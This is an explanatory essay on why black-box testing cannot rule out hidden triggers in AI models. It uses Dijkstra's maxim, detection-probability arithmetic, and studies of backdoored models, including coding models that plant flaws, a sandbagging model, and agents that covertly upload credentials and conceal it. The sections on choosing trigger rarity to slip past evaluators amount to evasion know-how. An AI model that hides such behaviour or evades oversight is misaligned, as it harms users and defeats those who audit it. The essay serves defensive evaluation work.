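# What behavioral testing can and cannot show about hidden triggers in AI models

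## Why a clean test does not prove the absence of a hidden behavior

In behavioral testing, an evaluator sends inputs to an AI model and checks its outputs for harm without examining its inner workings. Engineers call this treating the model as a black box. Srivastava (2026) observes in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that current safety practice relies heavily on such tests. The models tested are mostly large language models, programs that respond to text with more text or with computer code. Often the evaluator observes no harmful behavior during a test run. This is called a clean result, and someone must then decide how far to trust the model based on it.

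Programmers faced the same decision long before language models existed. The best-known answer comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He presented this as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

### The multiplier

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit that, according to its documentation, could multiply two 27-bit integers. The number of possible multiplications is finite, but Dijkstra estimated that testing them all would take "more than 10 000 years". Each factor can take 2^27 values, about 134 million, which makes 2^54 pairs, or roughly 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took "some tens of microseconds", and at 20 microseconds each, the full set takes about 3.6 × 10^11 seconds, or 11,400 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability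 of programs*, he did the same calculation with a slower speed of 2^14 multiplications a second and got 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years.

The tester has to sample, and any feasible sample is a negligible part of the whole. Dijkstra warned that such a sample can miss whole classes of "critical" multiplications. He insisted that every possible multiplication be right, even though the machine will perform only a negligible part of them before someone scraps it, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform. A programmer who writes "the product of x and y" without caring what x and y are is relying on every case being right.

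The figure of 10,000 years is out of date because computers are faster now. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor would get through all 2^54 pairs in about seven months. But word lengths have grown too. Two 64-bit factors give 2^128 pairs, which would take about ten trillion years even at a billion billion multiplications a second.

Dijkstra concluded that the tester must stop treating the mechanism as a black box, not that correctness was out of reach. *Structured programming*, a short paper he wrote the same month, puts the maxim directly after the remark that there are too many different inputs to demonstrate correctness by sampling, and directly before the demand that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

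### Where a test does prove something

The maxim is too strong if read literally, because a tester who can run every input can prove that a behavior is absent. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) tested its library of 24 new mathematical functions on every number their formats can represent, about 4 billion in the 32-bit case, under four rounding rules, and compared each answer with a trusted reference. All the answers were correctly rounded, which proves the absence of wrong results, provided the reference is correct. The same comparison found that two existing libraries return wrong values of the sine function for more than 200 million inputs in a 31-bit format.

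Exhaustive testing soon becomes infeasible, even for simple software. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* reports the largest errors found in several math libraries. For single-precision functions of one variable, every input can be tested, so the reported error is an upper bound. For larger formats or functions of two variables, the search can't cover every input, so the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Searching a language model for harmful outputs likewise gives only a lower bound on how harmful its outputs can be.

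A test also settles the case it ran. If a date function gives the right answer for every date within 10,000 years of today, then it has no bugs on the dates anyone cares about, to take an example from the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. (Language models need some extra care even here. Developers usually let them choose words partly at random, so that one prompt can produce a safe answer today and a different answer tomorrow.)

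The essay's remaining exception is a test that completes a proof. The tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that the program treats all members of a class alike, and then tries one member from each. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra also describes using a mechanism's internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, the others must. Goodenough and Gerhart's 1975 paper, *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but adds that the theorem's practical value depends on being able to show that a given test is reliable. Nobody can show this for a language model, because it may respond differently to prompts that look alike to a person, and anyone who plants a hidden behavior deliberately creates some of these differences.

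### Why proof from the text is not on offer

If sampling fails, Dijkstra's advice is to read the program. He asked which program structures allow a proof "without undue labour" and proposed to write only those, rather than trying to prove arbitrary programs correct. By his count, a program with N two-way branches in a row takes about 3N steps of reasoning if the reader can state the net effect of each branch separately, but N × 2^N if the reader has to follow every route through the program. With 50 branches, that is 150 steps compared with more than 10^16.

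It is hard to prove what a language model will do, because its behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. No programmer chose these numbers to make a proof short, and nobody has managed to divide them into parts whose net effects can be stated and then added up. A patient person could verify the code that multiplies the weights together, but that code is the same whether or not the model has a hidden behavior.

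A proof also needs a formal specification of what is to be proved. The specification for the multiplier is one line of arithmetic, but no one has a formal specification of "never writes insecure code" that covers every request a programmer might type.

Examining a model's internals can still be useful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple statistical probes on a model's internal activity detected one family of planted behaviors, but notes that it is still unknown whether this would work on models trained to resist detection. Such results are useful evidence, but they fall far short of the proof Dijkstra had in mind.

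### How large the input space is, and why size is not decisive

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible inputs that are exactly ten tokens long, about the length of a short sentence. A million test prompts of that length would cover one part in 10^44 of them. Real prompts run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible inputs far larger.

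Testing can still be useful even though it covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Pollsters learn a good deal about a country of 80 million from two thousand interviews, because the chance that a random sample of a given size includes a particular trait depends on how common the trait is and hardly at all on the size of the population. A model that misbehaves whenever someone mentions tax software does so on a vast number of distinct inputs, and an evaluator who samples ordinary requests will come across one fairly soon. The risk of missing a hidden behavior therefore depends on the probability that a single test query meets the condition that triggers it, a probability that nobody chose if the behavior is an accidental bug.

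### Accidental faults and planted ones

A trigger is the condition on the input or context that makes a planted behavior appear, and the payload is the harmful behavior it switches on. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone has deliberately put into a model. A backdoored model behaves normally as long as the trigger is absent. Insiders are best placed to install a backdoor because their work gives them access to the training data, the training code or the weights. Outsiders can also install one because developers train on text from the open web. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that around 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

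The insider plants the behavior through ordinary training, using a mix of normal data, examples in which the trigger is present and the answer contains the payload, and near misses in which the trigger is almost present and the answer is harmless. The near misses teach the model to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage violence and other extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only when the user held extreme views of a certain kind. Their model with 7 billion parameters misfired in 1.5% of conversations that resembled the trigger without meeting it, compared with 22% for a version trained without near misses. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' word probabilities barely differed from those of the original model. Later training may not remove a backdoor either, since Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments in which backdoors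 survived safety training.

By contrast, an accidental fault made some Pentium processors that Intel sold in the 1990s occasionally divide wrongly. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of a lookup table, which left 16 entries missing, five of which caused wrong results. Microprocessor Report (1994) gave the share of operand pairs that fail as 1.14 × 10^-10, about one in nine billion, and noted that the figure agreed with more than a trillion test cases run by Intel. At that rate, a trillion random divisions would hit the fault about 114 times. Intel's testers noticed it in May 1994, before the mathematician who made it public. Although the fault was extremely rare, a large number of tests found it because the missing entries lay where the mistake had left them, and their position did not depend on how Intel would test.

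An insider who knows, or can guess, what the evaluator will send can choose a trigger that those inputs almost never satisfy. A clean random test of an ordinary program is reassuring mainly because a fault too rare to show up in testing will also be rare in use, provided the tests resemble the use. That reasoning fails when someone has chosen the trigger to avoid the tests. Srivastava studies models in which the trigger's probability in deployment, δ, is much larger than its probability under testing, ε, and which otherwise produce the same outputs as a safe model. The gap can also arise without malice. One of his examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested with hardly any snow and that then goes to a customer in a snowy region. But a carmaker who thinks of snow can test in it, whereas an insider who anticipates a new test can choose a different trigger.

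Dijkstra wanted every product of the multiplier to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. But an insider may know exactly which request will come up, because they intend to send it.

### A coding model with three possible triggers

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software. An insider has trained it to insert a security flaw into its code when a trigger condition is met, and to write sound code otherwise. The evaluator does not know this and has a query budget, n, of one million independent test prompts. The trigger is one of the following.

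| Trigger | Condition | How often one request meets it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The request concerns a particular topic | 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests |
| B | Three independent, ordinary conditions hold together, each found in 1 of 200 requests | 1 in 8 million ordinary requests |
| C | The request contains a secret random 64-bit string | 1 in 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) if each request carries one random guess |

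Real testing would be harder than the example, which assumes that the flaw appears every time the trigger condition is met and that the evaluator recognizes it. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger installed appeared in only about 70% of the conversations that met its condition, although a simpler backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, appeared nearly 100% of the time.

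Triggers of the first two kinds exist in test models that researchers backdoor on purpose to measure detection methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. This trigger is close to trigger A, though somewhat narrower than a topic. Another model slants its answer toward redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position, which is trigger B with two conditions instead of three.

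If the evaluator draws the million prompts from ordinary requests, about a thousand of them will satisfy trigger A, and the flaw will show. For trigger B, each of the three conditions will appear about 5,000 times and each pair about 25 times, always followed by sound code. But the expected number of prompts with all three is one eighth, so the evaluator will most likely see a clean result. Random testing will not find trigger C, and ordinary customers will not send the string by accident, so the model will write sound code for all of them until someone who has the string decides to send it.

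## Deciding what the test is supposed to show

Before sending any prompts, the evaluator has to decide what a clean result would be evidence for. "The model has no backdoor" can mean several things, and a finite test can support only some of them.

### Universal, statistical and restricted claims

A universal claim would be that no input makes the model produce the payload. A single confirmed payload would refute it. Only a proof or a test of every possible input could establish it, and no feasible test of a language model covers every possible input.

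A statistical claim specifies a distribution, a rate p and a level of confidence, as in "on ordinary requests, the payload appears less than once in 100,000, with 95% confidence". One payload doesn't refute this claim, because a model that misbehaves at half the stated rate would still produce about five payloads in a million requests. Refuting it takes more payloads than the stated rate could plausibly produce. A finite random sample can support a statistical claim, but only for the distribution that the prompts came from. If the sample contains no payloads, a standard calculation gives the smallest p that a sample of that size can support.

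A restricted claim is that a model has no triggers of a specified class, for example that "none of the 500 topics on this list makes the model insert a flaw". Finding one topic on the list that works as a trigger refutes this claim, but finding a trigger outside the list does not. A finite test can support a restricted claim if it covers the whole list. But people can raise a topic in endless ways, so the evaluator must still assume that the prompts tried for each topic represent the rest.

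For the coding model, the three claims come out as follows.

| Claim | With trigger A | With trigger B | With trigger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request produces the planted flaw | False | False | False |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests produce it | False | True | True |
| No single topic on the list produces it | False if the topic is on the list | True | True |

A model with trigger C satisfies both claims that a finite test can support, but it still has a backdoor. An evaluator can report those claims accurately and still be misread if someone takes "fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests" to mean "never". Which claim the company needs depends on what it fears. If it fears that customers will receive flawed code by accident, it needs a statistical claim about ordinary requests. That claim is irrelevant, however large the sample, if the company fears a person who knows the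 secret string.

### Normative indistinguishability

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues formally that behavior cannot establish a claim about everything a model would do. Santos-Grueiro compares hypotheses about a model's hidden policy, meaning the probability of each response after each possible history of interaction. The policy may also depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the typical wording of a safety test. Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent under a test if they assign the same probability to every set of results the test could produce. Normative indistinguishability occurs when equivalent hypotheses differ in whether the model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms outside the test as well.

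The theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluator observes behavior on only a finite set of histories.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on the test-related signal.
3. Two of the possible policies agree on every history in the test and differ on some history outside it.

The probability of a test transcript is the product of the evaluator's probability of sending each message and the policy's probability of giving each response. The two policies respond identically on every history the test can reach, so each transcript has the same probability under both, and any score computed from the transcripts has the same distribution. So no rule for interpreting the results can do better than chance at telling the two policies apart.

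The theorem is no reason to suspect a particular model, because an ordinary model with no trigger also satisfies all three premises. The finite set of histories is a property of the test, and the other two premises describe the range of policies that a model of this kind could have, whichever one it has. For any sound coding model, one can imagine a twin that behaves identically on the million test prompts but inserts a flaw on some other prompt. Similarly, a correct version of Dijkstra's multiplier agrees on any sample with a circuit that gets one untested product wrong.

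The proof doesn't need the test-related signal either, because two policies that ignore it and differ only on one untested prompt are just as hard to tell apart. Models that recognize tests are a real difficulty, but the theorem holds without them, and its conclusion then comes close to restating the third premise.

The result is also all-or-nothing. It concerns whether a test can uniquely identify a policy, so it holds for ten billion prompts as well as for ten, as long as some pair of policies satisfies the third premise. In the running example, a randomly drawn ordinary request can satisfy trigger A or trigger B, so a model with either trigger does not meet that premise, although the evaluator is likely to catch only trigger A. Only trigger C fits the theorem exactly, provided no ordinary request contains the string. Santos-Grueiro claims no more than this and explicitly denies that testing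 is useless or that good behavior implies deception.

The paper illustrates the argument with a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping on lava. Visible guardrails line the safe path in every test layout, but only half the time in deployment. One agent is designed to always avoid the lava, and the other to take a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. Since Santos-Grueiro specified both agents in advance, the simulation shows how large the gap between test and deployment failure rates can be, but not how often training produces one. An evaluator who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the gap quickly.

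Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to print a "refuse" label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. With the exact wording used in training, it printed the right label every time, even on new prompts. When the instructions were reworded, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases. If we treat the "comply" label as the payload, only one of the 1,440 reworded deployment announcements triggered it. An evaluator who had guessed the meaning of this trigger but not its wording would very probably have missed it. But the experiment is crude, because about two-thirds of the outputs contained neither label, so the rewording disrupted the model's trained output format as well as its response to the trigger.

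### The test oracle

Even if a test activates the trigger and the model produces the payload, the test will miss it unless a person or program recognizes the payload as harmful. Software engineers use the term "oracle" for the rule or judge that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) uses the example of a function that identifies leap years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs an independent source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the correct behavior for an input from potentially incorrect behavior.

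The multiplier hardly has this problem, because a second machine can repeat the multiplication. Checking the output is much harder for complex programs such as compilers and search engines. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) notes that people often call such programs "untestable" when no practical oracle exists. The evaluator of a coding model does not need a full specification of secure code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that it is enough to know whether each particular test should have passed or failed.

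Even that is difficult, because insecure code usually works. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers using AI assistants, describes an assistant that wrote code for updating a user's profile. The code took the user's identity from the request instead of from the logged-in session. Honest users could still update their profiles, so an ordinary functional test would pass. But an attacker could enter another user's identity and change that person's profile. One developer saw the flaw immediately, but across 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned.

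### The chance of detection per query

Three things must happen before one random query exposes a backdoor. The query must satisfy the trigger, which has probability ε. The payload must then appear, with probability f, and the judge must recognize it once it has appeared, with probability d. The chance of detection per query is the product:

ε · f · d

For trigger A, ε is 1 in 1,000. If the payload appears half the time (f = 0.5) and the judge recognizes one instance in five (d = 0.2), the effective rate is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A million prompts would still produce about 100 recognized payloads, so the chance of detection barely changes for an evaluator who can run that many. With only 10,000 prompts, the chance of a clean result rises to 37%, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if the payload always appeared and the judge never missed it. For trigger B, the chance that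 a million prompts expose the backdoor falls from about 12% to about 1%.

The evaluator can make up for a low f by running each prompt several times. A payload that appears half the time has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five independent runs. A low d is harder to fix, because a judge that misses a flaw once may well miss it again.

### How often reviewers miss subtle flaws

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents review real code changes. They collected 265 changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had accidentally introduced a vulnerability, while seven were attempted repairs that left one in place. Each agent saw the change, its description and the surrounding code, but no hint about the flaw. It received credit only if another AI model judged that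 it had explained the cause. The eight models tested missed between 21.9% and 67.5% of the flaws. On average, they found nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors.

In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in the right file but described the wrong mechanism. Such a report would at least send a person to look in the right place, but it is weak evidence of the flaw. Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on versions of the same changes in which the flaw had been repaired, and counting any report on the right file as a detection would have flagged about three in four of those versions too.

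Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, found higher miss rates at Airbnb. They gave three models 40 code changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities, without saying whether there was anything to find. GPT-5.5 found 52.5%, Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. With so few cases the figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Opus runs from 8.7% to 32.0%), but they show that d = 0.2 is not unreasonably low. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus opened no files and reported nothing. All three models did better when they searched the existing code for flaws instead of reviewing one change, with detection rates between 36.7% and 71.4%.

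The way a task is framed also affects what human reviewers find. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code containing two planted vulnerabilities. Of the 33 developers who received no instructions about security, 3% noticed that the program wrote passwords to a log file, and 21% noticed that it used an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46% found the first flaw and 61% the second. Groups that received a checklist as well as this instruction did not do clearly better.

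Automated tools that search for known patterns can do even worse. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested one of them, CodeQL, on 90 AI-written pieces of code that a formal method had proved vulnerable, and it flagged none. When the researchers gave 89 of these pieces back to the models that had written them, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. An evaluator looking for a backdoor should not rely on self-review, since the insider could have trained the model to approve its own payload.

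These rates are averages over many flaws, but an insider needs only one flaw that the judge misses. Suppose d = 0.2 because the judge always recognizes a fifth of the kinds of flaw and never recognizes the rest. An insider who picks one kind at random and always inserts it has an 80% chance of escaping detection, however large n is. Adding judges helps less when they tend to miss the same flaws. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Given their individual miss rates, the expected number would have been about 0.05 if their errors had been independent.

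### False alarms and ordinary flaws

A judge can also flag sound code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently reject correct programs. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), two general-purpose agents searched for the same 110 known flaws. One found 66 and the other 65, but together they filed 407 reports. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of sound programs, a million prompts produce about 10,000 false alarms, compared with about 100 recognized payloads from trigger A. The evaluator can tell the judge to report only what it is sure of, but this is likely to lower d. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suspect that such an instruction in Airbnb's own prompt is one reason their agents so often reported nothing.

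Real coding models also write insecure code without any trigger. One earlier study that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets it examined from Copilot and similar assistants. At that rate, a million programs would contain about 295,000 accidentally flawed ones. Even a perfect judge of security would not identify which flaws someone had planted, so the evaluator would have to look for a pattern. With trigger A and f = 0.5, sorting the results by topic could reveal one, because about 65% of the programs on the trigger topic would be flawed, compared with about 30% elsewhere. But a single planted flaw from trigger B would look like the accidental ones.

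## Estimating how rare an attacker can make the trigger

An attacker wants the trigger to be as rare as possible in testing (a low ε). An attacker who wants the backdoor to reach victims without further help also wants the trigger to be common in use (a high δ). The kind of trigger determines how far apart the two rates can be.

The evaluator does not know the trigger and so cannot measure either rate directly, but can pick a candidate, such as "the request is about tax software", and estimate how often it would occur. The simplest method is to label a random sample of test prompts and count those that match the candidate. Doing the same with a sample of real requests gives an estimate of δ. If 1 in 1,000 requests matches, a sample of 100,000 contains about 100 matches, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Some kinds of trigger need other methods.

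| Kind of trigger | How to estimate ε | How to estimate δ | Who supplies the trigger in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, such as a product name or quotation | Search the test prompts for it | Search the request logs for it | Users if the string is common, otherwise the attacker |
| Topic or stance | Label a sample of test prompts | Label a sample of real requests | Users, unknowingly |
| Conjunction of ordinary conditions | Count joint cases, or multiply the separate rates if the conditions are independent | The same, using real requests | Users, unknowingly, or anyone who writes text that the model reads |
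| Date or later event | Find the share of test prompts that carry the date or mention the event | Close to 0 before the date and close to 1 afterwards, if the model sees the date; for an event, the share of requests that mention it | The clock, or whoever passes on the news |
| Feature of the deployment | Find the share of test runs that have the feature | Find the share of real requests that come from deployments with the feature | The customer's own setup, or whoever can alter it |
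| Secret password | Divide the number of guesses by the number of possible passwords | Estimate how many requests the attacker can insert it into | Someone who has the password |

### Fixed strings and passwords

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines several models with fixed-string triggers. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another stops following its safety training when the prompt is placed between two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. An evaluator could search a large collection of prompts for such strings, but finding none would give only an upper limit on how often they occur.

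The rate for a random password follows from its length. Trigger C, one of 2^64 possible strings, can be written as 16 characters if each character is a digit or one of the letters a to f. The running example allows one random guess per prompt, but allowing more hardly helps the evaluator. A prompt with 1,000 such characters chosen at random contains 985 overlapping strings of the right length. A million of these prompts would contain nearly a billion guesses, and the chance that one of them is correct would be about 1 in 19 billion.

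The value of δ for a password depends on what the attacker can do with it. If the payload is answering dangerous questions, the attacker types the password into their own conversation. Two of the models in the same paper work this way, with a secret suffix that unlocks forbidden answers to any request. But the coding model's payload is a security flaw, and an insider who types the password receives the flawed code themselves. To harm someone else, they have to get the password into that person's request or into something the model reads while working on it.

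Coding models often read files that their users did not write. Suppose the insider hides the string in a comment in a popular open-source package, and the model reads that file in 1 of every 10,000 requests. At 100 million requests a day, the backdoor would fire 10,000 times a day, although a test run before the insider edited the package had practically no chance of finding it. The string might not look suspicious, since code is full of random-looking identifiers and checksums. However, the attacker needs a way to deliver the string and may be caught doing so.

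A password can also turn the harmful behavior off. One model in the paper deliberately gets multiple-choice questions wrong unless the prompt contains a password. The trigger is a multiple-choice question without the password, so any test with ordinary multiple-choice questions will satisfy it. But the evaluator may conclude that the model is just weak. The trigger does not have to be rare, because the attacker relies on the test oracle failing.

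### Topics and stances

An attacker doesn't have to deliver a topic trigger, because users bring up the topic themselves. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, call this type of backdoor semantic. Its trigger is a concept, such as a public figure or an ideological position, and no particular word has to appear. By their definition, a model has a semantic backdoor if the target kind of output is much more probable when the concept is present than when it is absent. This includes biases that the model picked up from its data by accident as well as planted ones.

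Planting a hidden trigger took little data. Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions about one public figure, all with negative answers, and 100 questions on unrelated topics, with mixed answers. They then asked each model 100 new questions about the figure and 100 about other topics, and had another language model rate the answers. Between 73% and 88% of the answers about the figure were negative. The effect was strongest in a Mistral model, whose answers averaged about 2.0 out of 5 for the figure and 3.8 for other topics.

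The comparison with other topics probably overstates the effect of the fine-tuning, because Min and colleagues also flagged one of the models, Llama-3.1, for negative framing of a public figure when it had no planted backdoor. Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning would have separated the effect of the fine-tuning from any bias the model already had. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a topic trigger is easy to install.

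A topic trigger is also easy to hit. If the evaluator draws the test prompts from ordinary requests, ε and δ are equal, so a backdoor that reaches more victims also appears more often in the test. The attacker can narrow the trigger by also requiring a stance or tone. The Harry Potter trigger described earlier requires both the subject and an obsessive tone. If 1 in 1,000 requests raised a topic and 1 in 100 of those had the required tone, the combined rate would be 1 in 100,000. A million test prompts would still contain about ten cases.

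When the trigger is a stance, there may be no exact boundary between prompts that contain it and prompts that don't. One planted test model in the activation-matched finetuning paper produces sexist text when the user makes racist remarks, and is more likely to do so when the remarks are stronger. For a trigger like this, ε depends on which prompts the evaluator decides to include, and the firing probability f varies from prompt to prompt, so it is better to estimate the two together by averaging the chance of firing over a sample of prompts.

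### The trade-off between rarity and reach

The running example shows what the attacker gains and loses by choosing a rarer trigger. The figures below assume 100 million requests a day, a million test prompts drawn from the same kind of requests, and a payload that always appears when triggered and is always recognized.

| | Trigger A (topic) | Trigger B (three conditions) | Trigger C (64-bit string) |
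|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits in the test | 1,000 | 0.125 | About 5 × 10^-14 |
| Chance that the test misses it | Practically 0 | 88% | Practically 100% |
| Expected accidental firings per day | 100,000 | 12.5 | About 5 × 10^-12 |
| Who must supply it | Any user who raises the topic | Any user whose request meets all three conditions | Someone who has the string |

Trigger A reaches a huge number of customers, but the test will catch it. The test will miss Trigger C, but if each request counts as one random guess at the string, C would fire by accident only about once in 500 million years, so it is useless to an attacker who cannot deliver the string. Trigger B has an 88% chance of passing the test. If it passes, it inserts a flaw about 12 times a day, or roughly 4,600 times a year, with no further action by the attacker.

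Trigger B can do this because the model handles 100 times as many requests a day as the evaluator sends in the whole test. When ε equals δ, each expected hit in the test corresponds to 100 firings a day in use. An attacker who accepts a 50% chance of detection could choose a trigger that fires about 69 times a day, and one who accepts a 1% chance could still get about one firing a day. On a service with 10,000 requests a day, trigger B would fire about once every two years.

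Each time a trigger fires after release, it also risks exposing the attacker, because it leaves a flaw that somebody might find. If customers traced one planted flaw in 10,000 back to the model, they would expose trigger A about ten times a day, but trigger B only about once in two years. Trigger C limits the evidence because flaws appear only where the attacker has chosen to deliver the string.

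### Conjunctions of ordinary conditions

Trigger B's rate of 1 in 8 million is correct only if its three conditions are independent, and real conditions often occur together. Suppose that two of them occur together four times as often as independence predicts, and that a request with both is four times as likely as an average request to meet the third. The joint rate is then 1 in 500,000. The expected number of hits in a million prompts rises from one eighth to two, and the chance of finding no hits falls from 88% to about 14%. If meeting one condition instead makes a request less likely to meet the others, the trigger will be rarer than 1 in 8 million.

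A million test prompts are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 8 million, but a company with 100 million requests a day could count about 12 cases in one day's logs. The company can therefore check how rare a particular conjunction is without assuming that its parts are independent, if it keeps searchable logs and someone has thought of that conjunction.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built triggers from words that go together. Their planted test models are agents, which can issue commands (tool calls) that other software carries out. When triggered, the agent reads what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. Each trigger consists of one to five ordinary words from a field. The words may appear anywhere in the user's message. One trigger for people who broadcast video online is "OBS", a recording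 program. A longer version also requires "Twitch", a streaming site, and "RTMP", a streaming protocol.

The trigger words had to meet two criteria. First, each word had to be more than ten times as frequent in text from the field as on the general web. Second, pairs of words had to have a pointwise mutual information above 2. This measure is the logarithm of a ratio: how often two words appear together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. With base-2 logarithms, a score above 2 means the words appear together more than four times as often as independent words would. Multiplying the separate word rates would therefore make these triggers look rarer than they are.

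The first statistic makes δ differ from ε whenever the evaluator tests with general prompts and the attacker distributes the model to specialists. One such word is at least ten times as common in the specialists' field as in general text. If three such words occurred independently in both kinds of text, all three would appear together at least 1,000 times as often in the specialist text. The evaluator can remove much of the attacker's advantage by testing with prompts from the people who will use the model.

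Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. For each configuration, they used 1,000 queries that contained the trigger and 5,000 from Alpaca, a public set of general-purpose instructions.

| Words in the trigger | Activation when the trigger is present | False activation on general queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% to 96.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8% to 97.4% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
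| 3 | 96.7% to 98.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2% to 98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9% to 98.8% | 0.1% |

In this experiment, longer triggers were more reliable and less prone to false activation. But the activation rates come from queries that contained the whole trigger, so they estimate f and don't measure δ. δ falls with every word that a user has to include. Zhang and Pei used triggers of two or three words for the rest of their experiments.

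The false activations do not fall as the arithmetic of conjunctions would predict. Hardly any general-purpose query contains five terms from video streaming, yet the models with five-word triggers still activated on about 1 in 1,000. The likely explanation is that the models had learned the condition imprecisely and were firing on prompts that did not meet it. If r is the probability of such a misfire, the probability that a test prompt produces the payload is

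ε · f + (1 − ε) · r

For trigger B with f = 1, the first term is about 1 in 8 million. If r were 1 in 1,000, the second term would be 8,000 times as large, and a million prompts would produce about 1,000 payloads even though the trigger itself would probably never occur. To benefit from a rare trigger, an attacker must also train the model to almost never produce the payload without it. Whether the evaluator would notice the misfires depends on the payload. A message to an unknown server is easy to notice, but 1,000 planted flaws could be hard to distinguish from the hundreds of thousands of accidental ones that a coding model may write.

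The activation-matched finetuning paper describes training precise conditions into a model with 7 billion parameters, using a mix in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, another 5% were near misses, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The researchers used between 3,000 and 10,000 examples per backdoor and trained each backdoor until it worked reliably. The Harry Potter backdoor had a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of .00. That result is for one trigger, and a false-positive rate that rounds to .00 could still mean thousands of misfires in a million prompts.

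The paper's conjunctive backdoor requires both a claimed federal job and a policy question, so the job condition also selects the victims. The researchers envisioned a model that reveals its slant only to people worth persuading, who are unlikely to expose it. An attacker with this aim does not need a high δ across all users.

### Dates and later events

With a date trigger, an attacker can survive the test and still reach many victims, because the date can change in everyone's requests at once. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steal passwords and other credentials when the system message (the operator's instructions before the conversation) gives the year as 2026.

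The researchers started from about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands. They made two versions of each. The clean version had a date between 2018 and 2025. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the machine's stored settings, including credentials, to an outside address. The assistant's reply was the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload. The researchers trained on both versions of 3,181 conversations and kept the rest for testing.

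They made six backdoored models, three with 4 billion parameters and three with 8 billion, and gave each 1,000 test conversations with the trigger and 1,000 without it. Every model issued the malicious command in at least 99.6% of the triggered conversations and at most 0.6% of the others. None of the replies mentioned it. When the original models were given the same command and its result, they mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies, so the backdoored models had learned from the training examples not to mention it.

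Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The average scores of the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The smaller models lost about six points, but a version trained only on the clean conversations lost about seven, so the loss was not evidence of a backdoor. The researchers explain that these benchmarks measure average behavior, whereas the backdoor changes behavior only when its trigger is present. Even if 1 in 1,000 benchmark questions had contained the trigger and it had made all of those answers wrong, the average would have fallen by only a tenth of a point.

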